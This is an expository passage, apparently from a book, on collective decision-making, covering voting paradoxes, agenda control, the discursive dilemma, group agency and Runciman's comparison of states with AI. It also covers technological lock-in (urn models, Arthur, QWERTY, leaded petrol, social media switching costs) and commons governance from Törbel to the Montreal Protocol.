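Arrow's theorem shows that any procedure for choosing among three or more options has to give up one of the conditions. Some are easier to give up than others, and Arrow called the conditions "value judgments", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes. The theorem does not show that most votes end in a cycle or that groups cannot make decisions. It also does not apply when there are only two options, where majority voting works well.

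Many voting systems do not satisfy independence. Under the Borda count with four options, a first choice earns four points, a second choice three, and so on. In an example from *Social Choice Theory*, 15 people rank the options w, x, y and z, and z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter's true order is y, x, z, w. If she claims that it is x, y, w, z instead, x beats z by 52 to 51. Both of her rankings put x above z, and nobody else has changed theirs, but the group's order of x and z has reversed. She also has a reason to lie. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that any rule that always picks one winner from three or more possible winners gives some voter such a reason in some situation, unless the rule makes somebody a dictator.

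Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect more than rankings. Arrow thought it made no sense to compare how strongly different people feel, so his procedures treat a mild preference the same as a desperate one. The economist Amartya Sen disagreed, and took the theorem as a reason to also use information about people's welfare. A government choosing between a clinic and a tax cut may be able to do this by asking who is ill. This is harder in an election, where anyone can claim to feel strongly.

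### How a chair can lead a majority almost anywhere

A council rarely has just three options. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are dividing £100 among their wards, and each wants as much as possible for his or her own ward. Any money they don't allocate goes back to the government. Cara chairs the meeting and puts forward four proposals, each against the winner of the previous vote.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Who prefers it to the line above |
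|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting division | 33 | 33 | 34 | |
| First proposal | 50 | 50 | 0 | Ann and Ben |
| Second proposal | 0 | 51 | 1 | Ben and Cara |
| Third proposal | 1 | 0 | 2 | Ann and Cara |
| Fourth proposal | 2 | 1 | 97 | all three |

After the third vote, all three wards are far worse off than at the start, though a majority approved every step. Cara then collects £97 with unanimous support.

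The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that such paths are normal when several issues are at stake. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) treated each policy as a point in a space with one dimension per issue, and assumed that voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal. If every policy can be beaten by some other in a majority vote, a series of such votes can lead from any point to any other. With two or more issues, an unbeatable policy exists only if the voters' ideals balance each other in an unusually exact way. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to almost any smoothly varying preferences, as long as no two voters have the same preferences even over a small region. He also showed that the right agenda can lead a group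 to a policy that everyone likes less than another available one.

Cara's plan works only because her colleagues consider each vote separately. If they knew the whole agenda and looked ahead, Ann and Ben would accept the first proposal and then stop. Ben would see that accepting the second proposal for an extra £1 would leave him with £1 in the end.

A chair's power also depends on how voters' ideals are spread. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, measured this spread with the "yolk", which in two dimensions is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' ideals in half. A group with a smaller yolk is harder to steer. They found that moving a group towards the centre is much easier than moving it away, so they expected realistic agendas to end near the middle. The three wards are an extreme case, because each councillor cares about a different sum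 of money and they have little common ground to return to.

### Judges who accept the premises and reject the conclusion

Groups also have to make judgements that are consistent with one another, as a court does when it gives reasons for a ruling. For example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract and his conduct broke it.

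| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. He wins if the judges vote on the verdict, but loses if they vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from them. Legal scholars noticed this problem in the 1980s, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma.

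List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem of incoherent group judgements is not limited to majority voting. They required a procedure to accept any consistent set of views from each member, give every member equal weight, and give the same answer to any two propositions with the same supporters. The group's judgements also had to cover every question, contain no contradiction, and include everything that follows from them. No procedure can meet all these requirements if a group of two or more people has to judge two separate claims and whether both are true.

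The table nearly proves the result for three judges. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there were not both" each have two supporters, so a procedure that treats all judges alike and all propositions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. Rejecting them is too, because the court must answer every question and would therefore have to hold that there was no contract, that there was no breach, and that there were both. Similar arithmetic proves the result for groups of other sizes. The theorem resembles Arrow's, but neither is a trivial consequence of the other, as List and Pettit explain in a companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*.

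Real courts and committees cope by relaxing some requirement on how they combine votes. A court can derive its verdict from its votes on the premises, which means it no longer treats all propositions alike. This works only if members agree on which propositions are premises and which are conclusions, and they may not. A group can also give one member the final say, as companies partly do with their directors, or require a larger majority. With three questions, requiring more than two-thirds support for any answer rules out contradictions, but these three judges would then reach no decision on any of them.

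### Is there a will of the people?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker drew on Arrow and McKelvey to argue that the result of a vote depends on the voting system and the agenda as well as on what people want, and that outsiders usually cannot tell how much each contributed. He concluded that "the will of the people" was an empty phrase and that no government could claim to carry it out. He still thought democracy was worth having because voters could remove their rulers.

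If Riker is right, collective control by voting is mostly an illusion, since a group cannot achieve a goal it does not have. His own defence of democracy would also be weaker, because a meaningless election result is a poor guide to which rulers to remove.

The Scottish economist Duncan Black had already found an important class of cases without cycles. Suppose five people's favourite tax rates are 10, 20, 25, 30 and 45 percent, and each person likes other rates less the further they are from that favourite. Then 25 percent beats any lower rate with the votes of the people who favour 25, 30 and 45, and any higher rate with the votes of those who favour 10, 20 and 25. Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur when everyone's preferences have a single peak along the same line, and that with an odd number of voters the middle voter's favourite wins. The councillors' preferences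 do not fit any such line, because each of their options is somebody's last choice and the option in the middle of a line can never be anyone's last choice.

Many disputes involve more than one dimension, and legislatures have rules that separate them. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), Kenneth Shepsle answered McKelvey by considering voting on one dimension at a time. Suppose three parties have these ideal budgets for schools and roads, in billions: (2, 2), (10, 4) and (4, 10). Each prefers whatever is closest to its ideal. Separate votes give the middle figure on each issue, so the budget is (4, 4). The second and third parties would both prefer (5, 5), which is about 5.1 from their ideals instead of 6. But raising schools alone to 5 loses by two votes to one, because it moves the budget further from the first and third parties' ideals,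 and raising roads alone fails in the same way. If the rules forbid changing both budgets at once, (4, 4) is stable.

Shepsle and Barry Weingast developed this into a general account of how committees and limits on amendments stabilise the American Congress. Riker replied that legislatures choose their rules too, so a majority that dislikes the results can try to change the rules. But that takes time and effort, and members who do not know what they will want next year may prefer to keep the existing rules. The rules produce some of the stability, and the people who write them have some of the power that the chair has in McKelvey's model.

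The historical evidence for Riker's view is weaker than the mathematics. One of his best-known cases is a 1956 bill to give American states federal money to build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House of Representatives adopted his amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker argued that the original bill would have passed, and that opponents of any federal aid had backed the amendment to drive away the bill's southern supporters. If he was right, a majority preferred the original bill to no bill, a majority preferred the amended bill to the original, and a majority preferred no bill to the amended one. But the House never held a final vote on the original bill that year, so the majority for the original bill over no bill is Riker's estimate.

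In *Democracy Defended*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases, including the quarrels over slavery before the Civil War, and argued that the evidence for cycles in them does not hold up. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, place him among several scholars who consider cycles rare, but add that the field as a whole has not accepted this view. The question is hard to settle because legislatures seldom vote on every pair of options, and without those votes historians may miss a real cycle or infer one that never occurred.

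List and colleagues tested whether discussion brings people's preferences closer to fitting a single ordering of the options. They used nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people answer questions, spend a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, and then answer again. The thirteen issues ranged from electricity supply in Texas to the future of the British monarchy. They measured this fit by the largest share of participants whose rankings all had a single peak along the same ordering.

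That share rose by 0.101 on average. It rose by 0.134 on the ten issues that had received less public attention, but did not rise on the three most prominent ones (−0.006). The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. Where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, the share rose by 0.147 among participants who ended up better informed and by 0.052 among the rest. Agreement on first choices fell slightly on average, so participants were moving towards a shared view of what the choice was about rather than towards the same answer.

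Preferences on the prominent issues may have had little room to become more orderly, because people had already argued about those issues for years. Riker had suggested that discussion could give voters a common dimension, but he expected this only on minor issues. List and colleagues answer that an issue can be important without being prominent. A bigger limitation is that in all thirteen cases, one option beat or tied with every other before anyone deliberated. The polls therefore show preferences becoming more orderly, but not discussion breaking up a cycle. In addition, few electorates get a weekend of deliberation with balanced briefings.

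Riker's argument holds for questions on which majority preferences cycle. But if one option would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, the group does have a collective choice, and a chair or voting system that blocks that option thwarts it. Arrow's theorem does not show which kind of question is more common.

### When the group wants what its members do not

A group that fixes its inconsistencies can end up with views that none of its members hold. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own a firm and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. One worker doubts that the guard would work, another thinks the danger is slight, and the third cannot bear the loss. Each accepts the other two points, so every point passes by two votes to one.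 If those votes settle the decision, the firm buys a guard that all three workers oppose.

The workers could avoid this by voting on the purchase directly, but then their firm would have no coherent reasons to give a safety inspector or a new employee. The same problem can arise when a group votes on related issues at different times. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut other spending. If each vote follows the majority, the party may promise three things that it cannot do together. For others to be able to hold it to its word, the party must sometimes overrule the majority of its members on a particular issue.

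In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit call an organisation of this kind a group agent. It has judgements about the world and aims that it acts on in light of those judgements. Its views come entirely from its members' views, but not issue by issue, so nobody can work out what the firm will do about the guard from the workers' views on the guard alone.

Many social scientists, including Max Weber, have long objected that only individuals act. Somebody has to sign the order for the guard, and "the firm's decision" is shorthand for what a few people did under a rule they had accepted. List and Pettit agree that no extra force is at work, but reply that an observer who ignores the firm's procedure will predict the wrong decision. An individualist can answer that individuals maintain the procedure, so a full description of them would include it. That answer seems correct,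 so the two sides seem to disagree less than it first appears, and both accept that the workers get a guard that none of them wanted.

These three workers have lost little control, since they could change the rule at their next meeting. Members of a large organisation usually have less control. A saver may belong to a pension fund, which hires an asset manager, which holds shares in an oil company. The fund has a duty to seek returns, the manager has to match its competitors, and the company's directors have to satisfy the manager. Even if most savers would accept a smaller pension for less drilling, none of these procedures requires anyone to ask them. Each organisation added to the chain can move the aim further from what the savers want. Without any organisation, however, the savers would be as powerless as the drivers on the circular track. Collective control needs organisations that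 can stick to an aim, but the procedures that let them do so can also weaken their members' control over them.

### Runciman's artificial agents

The British political theorist David Runciman took this thought further in *The Handover* (2023). He argues that people have lived for centuries with powerful artificial agents, namely states and corporations. He starts from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as "an artificial man". Runciman describes both states and corporations as decision-making machines made up of people. In his account, they outlive their members, can do what no individual could, and have no conscience of their own. He calls their rise the First Singularity, borrowing a word that writers on AI use for the point at which machines transform human life beyond recognition. He considers AI a possible second.

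The comparison works well for durability and for aims. In 2015 the British government paid off the last of its undated bonds, some of which refinanced debts from the South Sea Bubble of 1720. The state kept its promises even though everyone who had originally made them was dead and few taxpayers knew of them. The workers' firm also shows that an organisation with no inner life can pursue an aim that nobody in it holds. This gives us reason to doubt that a machine must be conscious before it can act against its makers' wishes.

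The comparison between states and software works less well for their parts. A state's orders pass through people who can question them, leak them or refuse to carry them out. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. A program that passed every alarm up the chain would have reported an attack, though a less careful officer might have done the same. People also slow an organisation down, which gives others time to object. In other respects software is easier to manage than a state. Its owners can copy it, switch it off and test it on thousands of invented cases, while nobody can rerun a country to see how it would behave in a crisis.

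The word "artificial" therefore covers agents that relate differently to the people they affect. Citizens and employees are parts of a state or a firm, and their cooperation gives them some influence over it even when its procedures ignore their views, but they need not be parts of an AI system. Runciman worries most that the two kinds of agent will combine as states and corporations hand more of their decisions to machines. A government that did this could keep its laws, debts and name while depending less on its citizens.

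## How technologies and institutions become hard to change

Even a group that agrees on what it wants may find that abandoning an established technology, rule or course of action would take more money or effort than any party will accept. Economists call this lock-in. Often the original choice grew out of separate decisions rather than a collective one, and each decision made the next person more likely to decide the same way.

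### Red and black balls

An urn holds one red and one black ball. A person draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. In *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, Mailler (2023) describes urns of this kind as the simplest model of a process in which the rich get richer.

The chance of drawing red twice in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of drawing black twice is the same. That leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, then, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls. Something similar is true after any number of draws. A particular sequence of n draws with r reds has probability r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order of the colours. There are n!/(r!(n − r)!) such sequences, and multiplying the two gives

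P(r reds in n draws) = 1/(n + 1).

This does not depend on r, so every possible number of reds is equally likely.

In any one urn the share of red soon settles, because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. Before the first draw, the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Early draws affect the result most. If the first ball drawn is red, red ends up with the majority three times in four, while the thousandth draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

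Mailler gives a second procedure that produces exactly the same results. It picks a probability at random between 0 and 1, then keeps adding a red ball with that probability and a black ball otherwise. An observer with the full record of one urn therefore cannot tell whether red won by early luck or had a built-in advantage from the start. Salganik and colleagues avoided this problem in their music market by running eight worlds side by side, but a historian of technology has only one world to study.

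Chance matters less when one colour has an advantage. Suppose each red draw adds two red balls and each black draw adds only one black. Red's share then approaches 100 percent in the long run (Janson, 2025, *A note on Polya urns*), although black may lead for a while. In these urns, chance can decide which colour leads when the two are equally matched, but it cannot keep the weaker colour ahead forever. The weaker colour could stay ahead only if the leader's advantage became strong enough to shut its rival out.

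### How the worse technology can win

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) modelled this stronger kind of feedback. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose technology A or B for good. Half are type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it. In the example below, n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B.

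| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + n_A | 4 + n_B |
| Type S | 5 + n_A | 7 + n_B |

At first everyone chooses the technology they naturally prefer, so A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival. If A gets 3 ahead, type S starts to prefer it too, and nobody chooses B again. If B gets 7 ahead, type R switches and nobody chooses A again. The probability that B gets 7 ahead before A gets 3 ahead is 3/10, so B takes the whole market three times in ten. This can happen even though A suits the population better. When A and B have equal numbers of users, the combined payoff to one R and one S is 4 higher from A than from B. On average, the outcome is settled after only 21 adopters.

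A government that wants to rescue A has to act quickly. When B leads by 7, a subsidy slightly above 1 will get the next R to choose A again. When B leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 94. Arthur concluded that small subsidies do nothing for a technology that has lost, and that large ones may drive out the winner.

One of Arthur's examples of lock-in is the direction clock hands move. The hands of a clock made for Florence cathedral in 1433 run anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550. Nobody is worse off because clocks now run clockwise, so lock-in need not be harmful. Arthur also suggested that petrol cars beat steam cars because of a temporary lead in the late 1890s, though he urged caution about engineering claims of what steam might have become.

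The model's result depends on its assumptions. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the best dam sites run out, and such technologies tend to share a market predictably. Arthur also assumed that nobody owns A or B. An owner of A who knew the numbers in the table could give away the first few copies and secure the lead of 3. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that expectations can strengthen lock-in, since people who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it now.

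### The quarrel over QWERTY

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of harmful lock-in. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop the type bars from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines, so typists learned QWERTY, and other manufacturers adopted the layout. It stayed in use after the jamming problem disappeared. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a rival layout. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes David's claim that, in US Navy experiments, the Dvorak layout's greater speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

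Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing tests and reported "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. Dvorak himself appears to have been involved in the Navy's tests. In a 1956 test for the American government, typists retrained on his layout needed more than 25 days of four-hour sessions to regain their old speed, and with further practice they improved less than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Arthur had repeated a report that Dvorak's layout was 35 percent faster, but three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put its advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent.

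The size of the speed gain also affects how plausible lock-in is, because it determines how soon typists make up the time spent retraining. If retraining takes 100 hours, they make up that time in about 36 eight-hour days with a 35 percent gain, 250 days with a 5 percent gain, and about 540 days with a 2.3 percent gain. If it took only ten days, a failure to switch would be poor evidence of lock-in, because any large employer could have retrained its own typists and profited without waiting for anyone else. Employers might still have held back if they expected the typists to leave and take the new skill with them. In general, lock-in is most plausible when everyone would benefit from switching together but anyone who switched alone would lose out.

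Liebowitz and Margolis also set a demanding standard for calling lock-in a market failure. As Langlois (2009) puts it in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, the outcome must be regrettable afterwards and somehow remediable beforehand. QWERTY's lock-in could not meet this standard even if Dvorak's layout were much faster, since nobody in the 1870s could have chosen a keyboard from 1936. The standard makes sense for deciding whether to blame buyers and sellers, but it is too strict for deciding whether people have control, because a society can be stuck with a bad arrangement that nobody could have foreseen.

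Much of the dispute over QWERTY depends on who has the burden of proof, a theme of Peter Lewin's largely appreciative review of the critics' work. Forty keys can be arranged in more than 10⁴⁷ ways, and nobody can show that QWERTY is the best of them or has shown that a much better one was available. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, call the layout's supposed inefficiency a misconception that David's article helped to spread. David's more modest point still holds. Keyboards have this layout because of what typists had already learned, and it would probably have lasted even if it had been somewhat worse.

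Public pensions provide better evidence of costly lock-in. In many countries today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If a country decided that each generation should save for itself, one generation would have to pay for both its parents' old age and its own. Voters may keep the old system for that reason, even if they would not choose it when starting afresh. An analyst can estimate the cost of leaving without knowing which system is better.

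### Momentum, and the dilemma of timing

In Arthur's account, people lock one another into a technology by buying it. The American historian Thomas Hughes studied a slower process, in which organisations, skills and money build up around a technology. He called the result technological momentum. He thought people can shape a system fairly easily when it is young, but that it shapes them more as it ages, though a big enough shock can still change its direction.

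In a 1969 article he traced this through the German chemical industry. By 1913 the firm BASF had learned to make ammonia by combining gases at high pressure, and during the First World War it built enormous plants to supply explosives. After the war it had too little work for its engineers and equipment, so it used them to make methanol and later, as part of the combine IG Farben, petrol from coal. Then the price of oil fell, and the petrol could not compete with imports. In December 1933 the firm signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed a price for the petrol.

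The managers had alternatives at every stage, but their earlier investments made one look better than the rest. This was partly justified, because using an existing plant is cheaper than building a new one. Continuing would have been a mistake only if they did so because of the money already spent.

Momentum is one source of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harms become clear only once it is hard to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

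When leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, abandoning it would have required changes at only a few refineries. Fifty years later, refiners and carmakers had designed their products around it. The United States took from the mid-1970s until 1996 to remove lead from petrol for road vehicles, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol at the pump, stopped in 2021. Lack of knowledge only partly explains the delay. By 1925 several workers had died making the additive, and physicians warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. They could not prove it, and for decades the industry paid for most of the research.

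One response to the dilemma is to change a technology as soon as people suspect it is harmful. Suppose changing a technology costs 1 unit early and 20 units late, and one in ten suspect technologies turns out to be harmful. Changing all ten early costs 10 units. Waiting to find out which one is harmful costs 20, plus the harm it does in the meantime. If late change cost only 5, waiting might be the better policy.

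Collingridge therefore wanted to make late change easier. He favoured technologies that come in small units, take little time to build and need little upfront capital, so that people can find a mistake and stop. A country that builds ten small power stations one after another can change its plans after the second, which it cannot do halfway through building one giant station. But small units may produce more expensive power. The features that make a technology hard to leave also often make it useful, as with a telephone network that everyone has joined, so keeping options open means giving up some of those benefits.

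Others hoped that early assessment would help. The American Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995. The office could inform legislators but had no power to stop a technology. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) doubted that better information would be enough. He argued that democracies rely on people to organise when something threatens their interests, but people often learn that a technology has harmed them only after the harm is done, so their protests come too late. He also noted that a National Academy of Sciences report in favour of assessment repeatedly stated that assessment was not meant to restrain technology.

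### "What governs?"

Winner thought that political scientists, who usually ask who governs, should also ask "What governs?", meaning whether some requirements bind a technological society whoever holds office. His discussion of electricity shows how they could. He remarked that he voted for his electricity company every time he switched on his typewriter. Once people depend on electrical equipment for basic activities, somebody has to provide power stations, lines, fuel and trained staff, and even a minister who dislikes power stations will have to keep them running.

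Anyone who wants a result has to supply whatever it depends on, and Winner himself said that no occult force is involved. These requirements still leave many choices open. A minister who has to maintain the electricity supply can choose between coal and wind, or between public and private ownership, and can tax heavy users.

Winner used the phrase "technological drift" for many deliberate steps that add up to a result nobody chose. His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. The herders soon saw that snowmobiles would let them do the yearly roundup in one operation, so they stopped staying close to their animals through the winter. The reindeer went wild, and after that only organised teams of snowmobiles could catch them. Fewer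 calves were born, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. The machines also cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and leave herding. Within a few years a highly egalitarian community had become clearly unequal.

The herders knew what they were buying and got the faster roundup they wanted. But each purchase made the old way of herding less workable for everyone else, because families on skis could no longer bring in reindeer that had gone wild. Winner thought modern societies partly accept such results in advance. They expect new technologies to do more than anyone planned and call the overall result progress.

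His third idea is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust a goal to suit the tool they have, instead of choosing the goal first and then finding a tool for it, as they normally do. American colleges wanted to know how well applicants had been educated, and a machine could score multiple-choice answers cheaply. Machines could not mark essays, so the tests left writing out. Pupils practised what the tests measured, and an official of the testing organisation reported that teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing. The goal of a good education was shifting towards what a machine could score. The testers later tried to reverse this by adding an essay to the main test in 2005, but they made it optional in 2016 and dropped it for most pupils in 2021.

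### Ellul's stronger claim, and who benefits

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went much further than Winner. His subject was "technique", meaning all rational methods that aim at absolute efficiency in any field. He argued that people no longer really choose between methods, because they compare results and take the most efficient one, and "a machine could effect the same operation". Yet he denied that he was a determinist. According to The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he thought that ancient Greece and medieval Europe had limited technique, and that it became dominant later, when individualism had weakened the groups between each person and society.

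Winner admired Ellul but complained that no evidence could count against his argument. If someone suggests that planning or public opinion might restrain technique, Ellul replies that these are products of technique too. He also treats efficiency as though it had only one meaning. A city can design the bus network that carries the most passengers per pound or the one that leaves the fewest villages without a bus. Each may be efficient by its own measure, and somebody has to choose the measure. Dafoe's theory of competition also explains better than Ellul does why societies that prefer other goals would give them up.

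Constructivists, who hold that social groups shape technology, object to this way of speaking. The Frailest Thing describes the historian Leo Marx's warning that "technology" sounds like a thing with a will of its own, and that the word conceals relations between people. Saying that technology closed a factory, for example, hides the owners who decided to close it and kept the savings. The same objection applies to explaining German petrol by momentum. Managers with a plant to protect signed the 1933 contract with a government that was preparing for war and wanted its own fuel.

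Winner partly concedes the point. He says writers who see experts and systems in charge have to play down the influence of owners and financiers, and he leaves open whether the experts act only within limits the owners set. But the objection doesn't settle his question, because people can benefit from a path they did not design and could not leave. One way to separate the two explanations is to see what happens when the people in charge change. If new owners or a new government with different interests soon change course, the old ones were probably holding the technology in place. If they end up making the same decisions, the system's requirements probably matter more.

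### Telling lock-in from consent

Billions of people use social media every day, but it is hard to tell from their behaviour whether they like it or stay only because everyone else does. In 2023 the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported experiments with more than a thousand American college students that separate these explanations. They asked users how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the same university, including the user's own. On average, users would have paid $28 to have this done for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. The students had reason to answer honestly because their answers could determine real payments and deactivations.

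The change in sign when everyone left together suggests that much of the $59 was compensation for being left out. If users had stayed because they valued the service itself, they would have wanted compensation in that case too. A user in this position prefers staying to leaving alone, but prefers leaving together to staying. An analyst who saw only the first pair of figures would miss this and conclude that the platforms were worth a good deal to their users.

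The figures are averages, so they include users who would have hated to lose the platform. They come from students, who may care more than older people about what their friends are doing. A month without an app is also a small change compared with its disappearance. Even so, the right comparison is between leaving alone and leaving together, and it does not require deciding whether social media is good for people.

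Cloud computing, in which firms rent storage and processing power from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, is harder to judge. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year, which could mean that customers are satisfied or that they are trapped. The choices of new customers can help distinguish the two, because they have nothing to move. If they choose the same providers as existing customers, those providers probably offer a service people want. If they choose others, the cost of switching is probably holding existing customers back. Another test is whether more customers switch when leaving becomes cheaper. In early 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft each stopped charging departing customers to take their data with them. A rise in switching after that would have suggested that the fees had been a barrier. Continued low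 switching does not show that customers are satisfied, because rewriting software that relies on one provider's tools can cost far more than moving the data.

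## When societies have steered together

The students in Bursztyn's experiment would have paid to leave TikTok if everyone else at their university left too, but they had no way to arrange it. Other groups, from a Swiss village to almost all the world's governments, have found ways to agree on limits and keep to them. Some have tried and failed, often because members had a lot to gain by cheating or could cheat without being detected.

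### A village that counted its cows

In Törbel, a village in the Swiss canton of Valais, families owned their own grain fields and hay meadows but shared the high summer pastures. In 1483 the residents signed an agreement to manage the shared land through an association. A stranger who bought a field in the village got no right to use the shared pastures. From 1517 a family could send only as many cows up the mountain as it could feed through the winter, so nobody could buy a herd in spring and fatten it on the shared pastures.

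The rule was easy to enforce. The village counted the cows as they went up, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent. A family that slipped in an extra cow took its neighbours' cheese as well as their grass. An official fined offenders and kept half of each fine. Hardin's herder gained 0.7 by adding a cow. With a fine of 2, he would lose on average if the village caught more than 35 percent of cheats, which should be easy because cows are hard to hide.

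The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom took this case from the anthropologist Robert Netting and made it one of the main examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She compared it with other shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, some of which had lasted for centuries while others had failed. The lasting ones tended to have eight features, which she called design principles:

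- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
- Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- The users watch one another, or employ monitors who answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
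- In large systems, small groups run local matters within bigger organisations.

None of the clear failures in Ostrom's book had more than three of her eight design principles. But she had drawn the principles from the same cases, so they needed to be tested on others. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 later studies and found the principles well supported. Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011) studied 130 fisheries that fishers and governments managed together and found that the best predictor of success was strong local leadership, which is not on Ostrom's list, though quotas and social cohesion also mattered. Neither study can fully separate cause from effect, because villagers who get on well may find it easier both to make rules and to look after their pasture.

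Laboratory experiments avoid that problem. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight repeatedly decide how heavily to use a shared resource. When a lot of money was at stake, groups that could not talk earned about a fifth of the maximum possible. Groups that could talk between rounds earned nearly three-quarters, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own fines earned about 90 percent, after subtracting the cost of the fines. When the experimenters supplied the fines and the players could not talk, players punished each other so much that they ended up worse off than without fines.

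These results are evidence against the lesson many readers took from Hardin, that only private ownership or the state can save a commons. They do not refute his arithmetic, because the people of Törbel changed the payoffs. Their fines fit his own remedy, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Hardin's mistake was to treat a pasture without rules as the normal case. In 1994 he conceded that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons.

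Ostrom was careful about scale. The groups in her book had between 50 and 15,000 members, each within one country, and most depended heavily on the resource. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), she and four colleagues explained why global problems are harder. A treaty usually binds only the states that accept it, so a reluctant state can hold out for better terms. Users of a global resource differ more and know each other less. Villages can copy a neighbour's successful rules or learn from its failure, but there is only one atmosphere to experiment with. An agreement among insiders can also harm outsiders. Törbel's association kept outsiders off its pasture, much as a cartel keeps rivals out of a market.

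### Why the ozone treaty worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss. Once they had, governments tightened the treaty. They agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

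Few people had to decide, because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The American firm DuPont made about a quarter. It had resisted controls, but in 1986 it backed international limits. DuPont expected it could sell substitutes, and after the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, it preferred rules that also bound its foreign competitors.

The United States stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol's controls even if no other country adopted them. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports an American government estimate that the controls would cost the country $21 billion and, if it acted alone, bring it $1,373 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancers over more than a century. Such estimates depend on how much the analyst values future lives, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the benefit figure were sixty times too high.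 In terms of Hardin's condition, the country's gain from carrying on as before was smaller than its own share of the damage, so it did not face a trap.

Smaller countries had less reason to act, but the treaty gave them incentives to join. Members agreed not to trade CFCs with countries that stayed out. Each new member shrank the market left for the rest and made joining more attractive, as in Granovetter's crowd. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the switch. China joined in 1991, India in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations.

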